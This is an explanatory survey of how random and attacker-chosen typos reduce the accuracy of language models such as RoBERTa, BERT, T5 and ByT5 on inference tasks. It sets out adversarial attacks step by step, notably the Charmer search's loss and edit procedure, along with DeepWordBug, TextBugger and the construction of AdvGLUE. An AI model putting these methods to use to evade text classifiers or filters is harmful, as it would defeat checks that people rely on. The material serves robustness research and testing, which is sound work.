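A typo also lowers accuracy less than some other changes that don't affect the correct label. In another test, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.3%. That drop of 25.7 points is more than five times the drop from the typo.

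Adding the same phrase to the premise instead, five times, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 2.5 points. Aspillaga and colleagues think the models pay more attention to the hypothesis. If so, a typo in the premise would probably lower accuracy by less than 4.7 points, but they did not test that.

### More typos: the 2026 rerun

One typo per pair is a light test, and later studies add more typos. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on clean MultiNLI text and tested them at four noise levels. They mainly studied models that read text as an image, and included RoBERTa and BERT for comparison.

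They made the typos with MULTYPO, a program that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. It works in four steps:

1. It multiplies the number of words in the text by the chosen rate and rounds the result. This is the number of typos to add, so a rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words, not one for every ten letters.
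2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A 16-letter word is therefore twice as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word.
3. It picks a position in the word, favouring the later letters, where people make more mistakes.
4. It replaces a letter with a keyboard neighbour, inserts a letter, deletes one, or swaps two. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them.

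After adding a typo to a word, the program halves that word's chance of getting another. It never alters numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three", which keeps some labels in an inference test correct.

Zhao and colleagues asked people whether sentences with MULTYPO's typos looked natural. For English, readers accepted an average of 10 out of 15 sentences, compared with 4.8 out of 15 when the program made the same kinds of error without its keyboard rules. The language models in the study also performed better on the typos that followed the keyboard rules than on those that didn't. Losses measured with MULTYPO may therefore be somewhat smaller than losses from random letters.

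| Typos per 100 words | RoBERTa | BERT | XLM-R | Multilingual BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 76.2% | 78.1% | 73.6% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 70.2% | 60.9% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 69.0% | 73.9% | 67.8% | 61.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 65.5% | 67.8% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| 40 | 67.2% | 58.1% | 62.8% | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| Drop in points, 0 to 40 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 4.4 |

XLM-R is a multilingual version of RoBERTa, and PIXEL is one of the models that read images of text. All accuracies are for MultiNLI.

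With one typo per ten words, RoBERTa lost 5.8 points of accuracy. This is close to the 4.7-point loss in the 2020 test, where a single typo in a ten-word hypothesis would give that sentence the same typo rate. Each additional typo per 100 words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by roughly half a point up to 20 typos per 100 words, and by about a third of a point from 20 to 40.

The loss at the lowest setting may be understated because of rounding. At a rate of 5%, a text of fewer than ten words gets less than half a typo, which rounds to zero. Many hypotheses are this short, so they stayed clean if the program handled the premise and hypothesis separately. Tang and colleagues don't specify how they divided the typos between the two.

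The accuracies on clean text are lower than usual for these models. Tang and colleagues used the smaller "base" versions and fine-tuned them on only 24,000 pairs, about 6% of MultiNLI's training set. Their BERT reached 76.2%, whereas Raffel and colleagues report 84.4% for a BERT of about the same size. More fine-tuning on clean text would raise the clean accuracy, but it is hard to predict whether the drop caused by typos would grow or shrink.

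Small differences between the models mean little here. In their other MultiNLI experiments, Tang and colleagues tested on 2,000 pairs from each half of the data. If they did the same with typos, each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly two points, so the two-point gap between RoBERTa's drop and BERT's could easily be chance. However, RoBERTa was the most accurate model at every noise level.

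Eger and Benz aimed to alter 20% of the words with keyboard typos, which lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI by 13.5 points. Tang and colleagues found a drop of 10.4 points at 20 typos per 100 words. The results are reasonably close, given that the datasets differ and Eger and Benz's program can alter several letters in one word.

The rerun also confirms that typos break words into more pieces. At 40 typos per 100 words, BERT's MultiNLI input had 29.1% more tokens than the clean text. PIXEL's input became about 1% shorter because PIXEL divides an image of the text into fixed-size patches, and deleting a letter makes the text take up slightly less space.

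#### When a small drop is not a good sign

At the heaviest setting, 40 typos per 100 words, PIXEL lost only 4.4 points, or 7.2% of its clean accuracy, while BERT lost 23.7%. But PIXEL's clean accuracy was so low that, despite the smaller drop, it only matched BERT at that setting and scored 9 points below RoBERTa.

The smallest image-reading model in the study dropped only from 36.4% to 36.0% accuracy. But it had barely learned the task and was guessing with or without typos, so Tang and colleagues warn against reading the small drop as robustness.

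On sentiment analysis, the same level of noise lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 7.8 points, about half its drop on inference. XLM-R and multilingual BERT also lost more on inference than on sentiment. This fits the earlier point that an inference label can depend on a single word. BERT is the exception, dropping about 18 points on both tasks.

### T5 with one letter in ten replaced

The evidence on the original English T5 comes from *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023), which compares T5-base with BERT-base and GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next token, on the GLUE tasks. One of its eight text alterations replaces characters with a probability of 0.10.

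They report what share of its clean accuracy each model kept. Multiplying this share by the clean accuracy gives the accuracy with typos. The shares have only two decimals, so the last two columns are accurate to within about a percentage point.

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Share kept | Accuracy with typos | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (matched) | T5 | 85.8% | 0.68 | 58% | 27 |
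| MultiNLI (matched) | BERT | 84.1% | 0.67 | 56% | 28 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | GPT-2 | 81.8% | 0.66 | 54% | 28 |
| QNLI | T5 | 91.7% | 0.77 | 71% | 21 |
| QNLI | BERT | 90.8% | 0.77 | 70% | 21 |
| QNLI | GPT-2 | 87.1% | 0.75 | 65% | 22 |
| RTE | T5 | 65.6% | 0.83 | 54% | 11 |
| RTE | BERT | 64.1% | 0.82 | 53% | 12 |
| RTE | GPT-2 | 56.7% | 0.99 | 56% | 1 |

On MultiNLI and QNLI, the three models lost almost exactly the same amount of accuracy, so their differences in design, pretraining and tokenization seem to matter little at this noise level. T5 generates its label as text, but that made no visible difference either.

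The drops on RTE are smaller because the models' accuracy on clean text was already closer to the 50% that random guessing gets. T5 reached only 65.6%, and GPT-2 was barely better than guessing. Neerudu and colleagues rank GPT-2 as the most robust of the three models across all their tasks and alterations, but on MultiNLI and QNLI it kept slightly less of its accuracy under typos than the other two.

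Changing letters reduced accuracy more than removing words did. T5 kept 83% of its MultiNLI accuracy when the researchers dropped nouns and 90% when they dropped verbs, but only 68% when they changed characters. Unlike a dropped noun, a misspelled one leaves fragments that the model has to process.

It isn't entirely clear how many typos these sentences contained. Neerudu and colleagues illustrate a 15% setting with a 60-letter film review that has one letter changed ("delivxrs"). Changing 15% of the letters would have altered about nine, so the example looks more like 15% of the words. But the main experiment seems to have applied the rate to letters. If it had altered only one word in ten, BERT's 28-point drop would be about four times what Tang and colleagues found at that rate.

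At 10% per letter, about four in ten five-letter words get at least one error, so Neerudu and colleagues' experiment is roughly comparable with Tang and colleagues' heaviest test, which had 40 typos per 100 words. BERT lost 28 points in the first and 18 in the second. Most of that 10-point difference comes from BERT's clean accuracy, which was 8 points higher in Neerudu and colleagues' study. Its accuracy with typos was almost the same in both (56% and 58%).

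Neerudu and colleagues don't say whether they put typos in one or both sentences of each inference pair. Their examples of other alterations change both sentences, so they probably put typos in both too.

### mT5 and ByT5: deleted letters, repeated letters and odd capitals

Xue and colleagues ran a broader noise experiment in 2021 with mT5, the multilingual version of T5, and ByT5, their variant that reads bytes. They used the "Large" size of each, which has 1.23 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both models on English inference pairs and tested them on XNLI's other languages without training examples in those languages (zero-shot transfer). Accuracy on text without added noise was 81.1% for mT5 and 79.7% for ByT5.

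They altered both the premise and the hypothesis in five ways:

- **Deletion:** each character has a 10% chance of disappearing.
- **Repetition:** each character has a 20% chance of gaining one to three extra copies.
- **Spaced capitals:** every letter becomes a capital with spaces around it, so "an owl" turns into "A N O W L".
- **Upper case:** every letter becomes a capital.
- **Random case:** every letter becomes a capital or a small letter at random.

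They then ran two versions of the test, one with noise the models had not seen and one where they also added the noise to the fine-tuning text. The table gives the drops in points.

| Noise | mT5, unseen | ByT5, unseen | mT5, also in fine-tuning | ByT5, also in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Repetition | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Spaced capitals | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
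| Upper case | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random case | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

Of the five types of noise, deletion is the closest to ordinary typing errors. It reduced mT5's accuracy to 62.8% and ByT5's to 68.3%, although ByT5 had been 1.4 points less accurate than mT5 without the noise.

mT5's 18.3 points are well below the 27 that English T5 lost in Neerudu and colleagues' test, even though both tests altered about one letter in ten. Several things differ at once. Deletion removes information but adds no wrong letters, mT5-Large has more than five times as many parameters as T5-base, and the XNLI figure covers many languages. In Chinese, for example, a character often stands for a whole word or a large part of one, so deleting it is a different kind of error from deleting a letter. The mT5 result is therefore only a rough guide to how T5 would do on English.

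Repetition did less damage to both models than deletion, even though it adds about 20 letters on average to a 50-letter hypothesis, while deletion removes five. This is probably because repetition keeps every original letter in the right order.

Random case lowered mT5's score by 19.2 points, slightly more than deletion did, although it makes no difference to a reader's understanding. mT5's tokenizer has pieces for common words in their usual spelling, but it splits a word like "dOCtoR" into short fragments. The two tests with altered case cover only languages that distinguish capital from small letters, so their drops aren't strictly comparable with the others.

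#### Noise in the fine-tuning text

Adding the noise to the fine-tuning text reduced the losses in nine of the ten comparisons. For deletion, mT5's drop shrank from 18.3 to 10.2 points. ByT5 improved most on spaced capitals, where its drop went from 24.4 to 8.7 points. mT5 barely improved there.

The exception is mT5 with random case, which lost 25.7 points when its fine-tuning text contained the noise and 19.2 when it didn't. Xue and colleagues don't explain why. Learning to read randomly capitalized English may have made the model worse at applying what it had learned to other languages. A later section covers noisy training as a remedy.

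#### Why bytes help

ByT5 has no tokenizer and takes each byte of text as a separate input. English letters are one byte each, so if someone types "doctro" for "doctor", ByT5 receives the same six bytes with the last two swapped, whereas a tokenizer might give the two spellings unrelated tokens. ByT5 still has to learn that the spellings mean the same thing, but its input preserves their similarity.

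The two models also differ in depth and in how they use their parameters. ByT5-Large has 36 encoder layers and mT5-Large has 24. About 42% of mT5-Large's parameters store vectors for its vocabulary, while ByT5 uses nearly all of its parameters in the layers that process the text. Xue and colleagues built several variants to separate these factors, but compared them only on clean text. Reading bytes probably explains most of ByT5's advantage on noisy text, though the noise experiment doesn't prove it.

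#### What bytes cost

ByT5's main drawback is speed. It reads text as bytes, and an mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average, so ByT5's sequences are about four times as long for the same text. On XNLI, ByT5 labels pairs 6.4 to 9.5 times more slowly than mT5, depending on model size. On the researchers' hardware, the small mT5 handled 8,632 pairs per second and the small ByT5 handled 1,339.

Natural language inference is close to the worst case for ByT5's speed. ByT5 has a large encoder and a small decoder, which saves time on tasks with long outputs. In this task, the input is two sentences and the output is a single digit representing the label, so the small decoder saves almost no time. ByT5 was about as fast as mT5 on a task that converts single words into phonetic symbols.

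Training also takes longer, but the difference is smaller. Pretraining takes about a third longer, and ByT5-Large needed 1.2 times as many fine-tuning steps as mT5-Large to reach its best accuracy on XNLI.

ByT5 can also be less accurate on clean text. In zero-shot XNLI, it scored 0.7 to 1.4 points below mT5 at the three largest sizes, matched it at the second smallest (both 75.4%), and scored higher at the smallest (69.1% against 67.5%).

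Whether ByT5 is a better choice than mT5 depends on how much of the text is noisy. ByT5-Large is 1.4 points less accurate than mT5-Large on clean pairs, but it loses 6.9 fewer points when 10% of the characters are missing. It is therefore more accurate overall once more than about 20% of the pairs have this much noise. Below that share, mT5-Large is both faster and more accurate. With lighter noise, the share would need to be higher.

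### From 5% to 25% of characters

In 2021 Kartikay Bagla, Kumar and colleagues extended the group's earlier work on BERT to five more models and to further tasks, including question answering and summarization. They replaced 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the characters in each text with neighbours on the keyboard. Because these rates are per character, they affect a larger share of words. At 5%, about 23% of five-letter words have an error, and at 25% about three quarters do.

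This study provides limited evidence about inference because it included no inference tasks. The researchers also added the typos before splitting the data, so the models were trained and tested on the same kind of typos. The losses would probably be larger if the models had not seen such typos in training.

The task closest to inference is STS-B, in which a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. ALBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

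| Characters replaced | RoBERTa | BERT | ALBERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.883 |
| 5% | 0.848 | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.746 |
| 10% | 0.761 | 0.624 | 0.590 | 0.571 |
| 15% | 0.668 | 0.490 | 0.388 | 0.449 |
| 20% | 0.513 | 0.398 | 0.232 | 0.336 |
| 25% | 0.497 | 0.355 | 0.252 | 0.288 |

The four models scored within 0.023 of each other on clean text, but typos widened the gaps. RoBERTa scored higher with 15% of characters replaced than any of the others did with 10%. At the highest typo level, RoBERTa had lost 45% of its clean score and BERT had lost 60%.

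RoBERTa's advantage here is much clearer than in the inference tests, where it lost only slightly fewer points than BERT. One plausible reason is that the training text was noisy and RoBERTa may be better at learning from the typos in it. Kumar and colleagues leave the cause open.

The losses grow unevenly. BERT's score fell fastest between typo rates of 5% and 10%, and much more slowly after 20%, when it had little further to fall. ALBERT's score rose slightly between 20% and 25%. The extra typos are unlikely to have helped, so differences of about 0.02 in this table are probably due to chance.

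Sentiment scores fell much less. With 25% of characters replaced, RoBERTa's F1 score went from 0.947 to 0.805 on long film reviews and from 0.933 to 0.733 on single sentences from reviews. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A long review contains many signs of the writer's opinion, so a model can miss most of the words and still classify it correctly. Inference is probably more like comparing two sentences, which leaves less room for error, although a fall in correlation can't be converted into a fall in accuracy.

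The study tests T5 only on summarizing US congressional bills. Each summary is scored from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with one written by a person. As the noise rose to 25%, T5-base's score fell from 60.8 to 50.0, and the smaller T5's fell from 57.0 to 43.8.

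## How much accuracy typos cost when an attacker chooses them

An attacker who picks the typos can lower RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI from 88% to zero, and for most pairs, changing one character in the hypothesis is enough. Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed this in 2024 with an attack called Charmer. Some of its edits change what the hypothesis means, so zero overstates the damage. Even after a generous correction for those edits, the loss is more than 50 points, compared with four or five for one random typo.

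### How the search works

The attack program sends an altered hypothesis to the model, reads the model's score for each label, and uses the scores to choose the next alteration. To compare alterations, it needs a number that shows how close the model is to a mistake, known as the loss. Charmer uses this one:

loss = highest score among the wrong labels − score of the correct label

The loss is negative when the model is right and reaches zero when a wrong label's score equals the correct label's. Suppose the correct label is "entailment" and the model's scores are 3.1 for entailment, 1.2 for neutral and −0.5 for contradiction. The loss is 1.2 − 3.1 = −1.9. A typo that raises the loss to −0.4 doesn't change the model's answer, but adding a second typo may change it.

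Charmer repeats four steps:

1. It puts a space in place of each character and into each gap between characters, one at a time, and records the loss. (If the character is already a space, it deletes it.)
2. It keeps the 20 places with the highest loss.
3. At each of these places, it tries every character that occurs in the dataset, and also tries a deletion.
4. It keeps the version with the highest loss. If the model now gives a wrong label, the attack has succeeded. If not, the program returns to step 1 with the altered text, and gives up after ten edits.

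The ten-word hypothesis from the earlier section has 50 letters and 9 spaces. These 59 characters and the 60 gaps around them give an attacker 119 places to edit. The MultiNLI test uses 81 different characters, so each place has 82 options, which makes almost 10,000 possible single edits. Two edits allow tens of millions of combinations. Charmer runs the model 119 times to rank the places and 1,640 times to test edits at the 20 highest-ranked places, so each round takes about 1,760 runs.

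Because this shortcut keeps only the best version from each round, it may never try two edits together that might fool the model only in combination. Accuracy under Charmer is therefore still an upper limit on robust accuracy.

### Four attacks

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which scores each word by how much it matters to the model's answer, then misspells the highest-scoring words. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the typos themselves are random.

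*TextBugger* (2018) presents an attack of the same name that also starts by ranking the words. It then tries a sample of edits on each important word and keeps the best one. Some edits replace the whole word, as in one RTE example where TextBugger changed "biggest" to "largest". Its results therefore mix typos with synonym substitution.

Pruthi and colleagues' program tries every permitted edit, without ranking anything first, until one changes the model's answer. If none does, it keeps the edit that lowered the model's confidence most and tries all the permitted edits on the remaining words. It follows the spelling restrictions described earlier and replaces letters with ones from neighbouring keys, so its typos look more like accidents than those of the other attacks.

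| Attack | Where it edits | How it picks the edit | Ranks again after each edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Most important words | At random | No |
| TextBugger | Most important words | Best of a sample, including whole-word replacements | No |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Inner letters of longer words | Tries every permitted edit | Doesn't rank |
| Charmer | 20 most sensitive characters or gaps | Tries every character in the dataset | Yes |

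### What the attacks did to RoBERTa

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran all four attacks on RoBERTa models already fine-tuned for each task. The models came from TextAttack, a public toolkit for testing language models. The attacks changed only the hypothesis in each pair, and were run on 1,000 pairs from MultiNLI (matched), 1,000 from QNLI and all 277 in their RTE test.

They report attack success rates but not RoBERTa's clean accuracy, which is needed to convert those rates into accuracy under attack. The clean accuracy can be worked out from the rates. On MultiNLI, three of the success rates are 52.84%, 78.41% and 86.36%, which match 465, 690 and 760 out of 880 to two decimal places, so RoBERTa must have labelled 880 of the 1,000 pairs correctly before the attack. The same method gives 917 out of 1,000 on QNLI and 217 out of 277 on RTE. The RTE figure, 78.3%, is close to the 79.4% that TextAttack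 lists as this model's best score.

| Task and clean accuracy | Attack | Success rate | Mean edit distance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, 88.0% | Pruthi and colleagues | 52.8% | 1.36 | 41.5% |
| MultiNLI, 88.0% | DeepWordBug | 78.4% | 2.79 | 19.0% |
| MultiNLI, 88.0% | TextBugger | 86.4% | 5.41 | 12.0% |
| MultiNLI, 88.0% | Charmer | 100% | 1.17 | 0% |
| RTE, 78.3% | Pruthi and colleagues | 49.3% | 1.21 | 39.7% |
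| RTE, 78.3% | DeepWordBug | 62.7% | 1.83 | 29.2% |
| RTE, 78.3% | TextBugger | 71.4% | 3.91 | 22.4% |
| RTE, 78.3% | Charmer | 97.2% | 1.61 | 2.2% |
| QNLI, 91.7% | Pruthi and colleagues | 17.4% | 1.54 | 75.7% |
| QNLI, 91.7% | DeepWordBug | 64.3% | 5.07 | 32.7% |
| QNLI, 91.7% | TextBugger | 67.4% | 9.08 | 29.9% |
| QNLI, 91.7% | Charmer | 97.9% | 2.20 | 2.0% |

Charmer had the highest success rate on all three tasks and used the fewest edits on MultiNLI. Its average edit distance on RTE and QNLI was higher than that of Pruthi and colleagues' attack, but the averages cover only successful attacks, and Charmer also succeeded on harder pairs, which tend to need more edits.

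Charmer's successful attacks on MultiNLI averaged 1.17 edits, and each needed at least one, so at most about 17% needed more than one. Inserting, deleting or replacing a single character was enough to make RoBERTa misclassify at least 82% of the pairs it had classified correctly. If the attacker could make only one edit, RoBERTa's accuracy would be at most about 15%.

A faster version of Charmer edits only the most sensitive place in each round. It still made RoBERTa mislabel every MultiNLI pair, with an average of 1.36 edits. Each edit to the ten-word hypothesis takes about 200 runs of the model. An attacker can therefore easily find such edits without an extensive search.

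Charmer needed about twice as many edits to change RoBERTa's predictions on QNLI. The QNLI hypotheses are sentences from reference articles and tend to be longer, so one damaged word leaves more of the text intact.

The comparison between the attacks isn't entirely fair. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the rival attacks at their default settings, which may have allowed different numbers of edits. Pruthi and colleagues' attack also has strict spelling rules that Charmer doesn't have. Those rules partly explain its low success rates, which therefore aren't evidence that RoBERTa is robust.

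Pruthi and colleagues' attack is more relevant, though, to anyone worried about typos that look accidental. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI by 46.5 points, about ten times the drop from one random typo.

BERT did no better than RoBERTa. Charmer made BERT mislabel every MultiNLI pair it had originally labelled correctly, with an average of 1.14 edits. In 2020, Jones and colleagues had lowered BERT's MultiNLI accuracy from 84.6% to 0.7% by allowing a typo in every word, but Charmer needed far fewer typos.

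Inference seems more fragile than sentiment analysis under attack, as it was under random typos. With one edit, Charmer fooled BERT on 64% of the film-review sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and on at least 85% of such examples in MultiNLI.

### Why one chosen character does so much more damage than a random one

The 4.7-point loss that Aspillaga and colleagues measured is an average over the typos their program happened to produce. Accuracy under attack is closer to robust accuracy because it depends on the worst typo the search can find for each pair. If 50 of the roughly 10,000 single edits to a hypothesis would make the model misclassify the pair, a random edit has a 0.5% chance of doing so, but a search that tries every edit is certain to find one that does.

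Together, the random-typo and Charmer results suggest that only a small share of possible edits are harmful, but that almost every hypothesis has at least one. The experiments don't match exactly, because Aspillaga and colleagues used the large version of RoBERTa and tested only swaps and keyboard errors, while Charmer can also insert digits, capitals and punctuation.

If this explanation is right, an attacker with more options should lower accuracy more. Pruthi and colleagues' results for BERT on film reviews fit this prediction. In a word like "beautiful", their rules allow 6 swaps and 7 deletions, but about 200 insertions.

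| Kind of edit allowed | BERT's accuracy on film reviews after one chosen edit |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Swap | 64.1% |
| Deletion | 59.2% |
| Keyboard-neighbour replacement | 54.3% |
| Insertion | 46.2% |

Of these errors, insertions lowered accuracy the most under attack, even though they leave all the original letters in place. This is probably because the attacker has so many possible insertions to choose from.

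The number of options an attacker has also explains why BERT did worse under attack than an older model, a BiLSTM that looks up whole words. In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, one chosen typo of any kind lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% and BERT's from 90.3% to 45.8%. The BiLSTM treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so an attacker gains little by trying different ones. BERT splits different misspellings into different pieces, which gives the attacker hundreds of distinct inputs to try.

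Some published "attacks" place typos at random. *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks* (Murali, 2020) reports that one swap lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.5% to 59.2% and a second lowered it to 39.9%, but the program picks the position of each swap at random. The two lower figures are also identical to those that Pruthi and colleagues give for one and two deletions on film reviews, so the paper's results, including those for a related model called MT-DNN, are too doubtful to use as evidence about either random or attacker-chosen typos.

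### What the attacker needs

Charmer works without access to the model's internals, but it requires the model's score for every label and hundreds or thousands of model runs per pair. A public service that returns only a label, or that limits the number of requests, would be harder to attack this way. Pruthi and colleagues similarly argue that a real attacker may get only a few tries, so worst-case accuracy is a pessimistic estimate of accuracy in practice.

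An attacker without such access can search for typos that fool a different model and hope they also fool the target. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this and found much lower success rates than in direct attacks. The highest was 55%, on MultiNLI, when typos chosen to fool BERT were used against RoBERTa.

### Whether the altered hypotheses keep their meaning

These success rates measure model errors only if the edits leave the correct label unchanged. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not ask people to check this. They used a program that turns the original and edited sentences into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. For RoBERTa on MultiNLI, the average similarity was 0.84 out of 1. That score can't establish whether the correct label changed, because a harmless typo may lower it and the loss of a "not" may hardly affect it.

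They do print examples of Charmer's attacks on BERT, three for each inference task. The MultiNLI examples are the most worrying:

| Original | Altered | Change in BERT's answer | Does the meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone really **likes** the newest benefits | Everyone really **Yikes** the newest benefits | Neutral to contradiction | Doubtful |
| The articles are **not** able to be searched (shortened) | The articles are **Got** able to be searched | Contradiction to entailment | No |
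| I like him for the most **part** (shortened) | I like him for the most **p4art** | Entailment to neutral | Yes |

In the second example, the edit removes "not". Someone who saw only the altered sentence would probably think the articles can be searched, so BERT's new answer is reasonable. In the first, the verb is gone and "Yikes" suggests dismay, so "contradiction" is at least defensible. Both edits change the first letter of a word, which Pruthi and colleagues' rules forbid. But an edit can follow those rules and still change the meaning, as when their own attack changed "likes" to "lies" in the sentence from the first example.

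The six examples from RTE and QNLI are still easy to understand. They include "biggeAt" for "biggest", "for$ce" for "force" and "a2campaign" for "a campaign". Nine examples are far too few to estimate how often Charmer changes the meaning, but they show that it happens.

Charmer's most common edits are inserted punctuation marks and symbols such as brackets, commas and dollar signs. Most of these edits probably don't change the meaning, but they make many sentences look less like ordinary typing. Charmer's results are therefore a better guide to deliberate tampering than to accidental typos.

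Pruthi and colleagues ran a small human study on film reviews. Of 50 reviews that their attack caused a model to misclassify, 48 kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. Inference labels are easier to change by accident, so this result may not apply to inference.

### AdvGLUE: attacks that people have checked

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE test set from attacked examples that human readers had approved. It covers MultiNLI, RTE and QNLI, plus sentiment analysis and duplicate-question detection. Typos are one of several kinds of attack in it.

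TextBugger generated the typos using five character edits: inserting a space in a short word, deleting a character, replacing a character with its keyboard neighbour, replacing a character with a lookalike such as "0" for "o", and swapping two characters. In one MultiNLI example, changing "matching" to "mathcing" in the premise changed the models' answer from entailment to contradiction. The hypothesis, "What about matching programs?", kept the correct spelling, so the word no longer matched across the two sentences.

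Each example had to pass four checks:

1. Wang and colleagues attacked three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models). A typo that fooled one of them also had to fool the other two.
2. It could change no more than 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five readers had to agree on a label for the altered text.
4. That label had to be the original one.

The readers were paid crowdworkers who had first scored at least 85% on a training batch of unaltered examples. An appendix to *Adversarial GLUE* shows how many of TextBugger's successful attacks failed at each stage:

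| Outcome | MultiNLI | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to fool the other two models | 42.6% | 42.0% | 59.2% |
| Changed too many words | 37.7% | 42.2% | 25.3% |
| Readers disagreed on the label | 5.5% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Readers agreed on a different label | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Kept | 12.9% | 11.7% | 7.1% |

On MultiNLI, the two automatic checks removed 80% of Wang and colleagues' typo examples before anyone read them, and the readers rejected only another 7%. For typos, this breakdown doesn't support the claim in their summary that around 90% of attacked examples change the original meaning or mislead human readers.

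The readers' judgments are the best available evidence of how often typos chosen by an attacker make the original label unreliable. Of the MultiNLI examples they saw, readers kept the original label for 65%, disagreed too much among themselves on 28%, and chose a different label for 7%. They kept the original label for 74% of RTE examples and only 46% of QNLI examples.

Some of the disagreement would occur even without typos. On unaltered MultiNLI pairs, the same pool of readers gave the correct label 80% of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, about a quarter of unaltered pairs would also fail the four-out-of-five test. The typos may therefore account for less than half of the rejections.

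If 35% of Charmer's successes on MultiNLI were invalid, the same share that the readers rejected, and no other edit would have worked on those pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy under attack would be about 31% instead of zero, still a drop of 57 points. If only the 7% with a clearly different label were invalid, its accuracy would be about 6%. Both numbers are rough estimates because the two attacks use different edits.

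Counting only the typos that passed all four checks gives a much stricter estimate. TextBugger found such a typo for 8.9% of the MultiNLI pairs that the attacked models had labelled correctly, 10.0% of those in RTE and 5.9% of those in QNLI. These figures are close to a minimum, because a typo that fools only one model can still be a valid attack on that model.

#### How RoBERTa and T5 scored

Wang and colleagues then tested the large versions of RoBERTa and T5 on the finished test set. The inference scores combine every kind of attack, including distracting phrases, paraphrases and difficult examples written by people. Typos make up 22% of the MultiNLI examples and 14% of the RTE and QNLI examples.

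| Task | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, AdvGLUE | T5, clean | T5, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (matched) | 89.7% | 50.8% | 89.0% | 48.4% |
| MultiNLI (mismatched) | 89.9% | 39.6% | 89.2% | 39.0% |
| RTE | 86.6% | 45.4% | 84.1% | 62.8% |
| QNLI | 94.1% | 52.5% | 93.8% | 57.6% |

Scores for typos alone are available only as an average over all five tasks, two of which aren't inference. RoBERTa averaged 57.2%, T5 67.9% and BERT 32.0%. People found the same kind of text much easier, with individual readers matching the majority label on the MultiNLI typo examples 91% of the time.

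The gap between a model's clean score and its AdvGLUE score overstates how much accuracy the model would ordinarily lose to such typos. AdvGLUE leaves out every pair on which the attack failed, so three models had already misclassified all of its automatically attacked examples. A model that scores 57% on them would do much better on a normal test set with the same kind of typos.

The selection also puts RoBERTa and BERT at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues used versions of both to choose the examples. They did not use T5, which may explain some of its 11-point lead over RoBERTa on typos. Wang and colleagues respond to this concern by noting that ELECTRA, which they also did not use, scored lower than RoBERTa overall. ELECTRA also did worse on typos, with 45.1%.

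The RoBERTa tested on these typo examples had the same design as the copy attacked earlier, but was fine-tuned separately with a different random seed. It answered more than half of the examples correctly, even though they had fooled the earlier copy. Many of the weak spots that an attacker finds therefore seem to be specific to one trained model, and fine-tuning it again would move them. That offers little protection against an attacker who can query the new version and repeat the search.

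## How typos differ from synonym substitution

Instead of misspelling words, an attacker can replace them with words of similar meaning. The best of these synonym attacks fool RoBERTa on MultiNLI almost as often as the best typo attack, but they make larger edits that are more likely to change the correct label.

### One hypothesis, altered by a typo and by a synonym

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "Two dogs are running outdoors". The table shows what happens when one word of the hypothesis changes.

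| Change | Hypothesis | Edit distance | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two dogs are running outdoors | 0 | Entailment |
| Typo | Two dogs are runing outdoors | 1 | Entailment |
| More specific word | Two dogs are sprinting outdoors | 4 | Neutral |
| More general word | Two dogs are moving outdoors | 4 | Entailment |

If "running" is misspelled as "runing", a reader notices the mistake and repairs it, because "runing" isn't a word. *TextFlint* (2021), which presents a toolkit for testing language models, describes a typo as damage to a word's form that leaves its meaning intact. If "sprinting" replaces "running" in the hypothesis, the sentence still reads naturally, so a reader has no reason to suspect a change. But dogs can run without sprinting, so a premise that they are running no longer determines whether the hypothesis is true.

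The toolkit's own example of a synonym has the same problem. It changes "He loves NLP" (natural language processing) to "He likes NLP" and treats the two as equivalent. That works for sentiment analysis, where both are positive, but not for inference, because the premise "He likes NLP" does not entail "He loves NLP".

Fluency measures can penalise a typo more than a word substitution that reverses a sentence's meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues illustrate this with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text (lower means more fluent). GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045.

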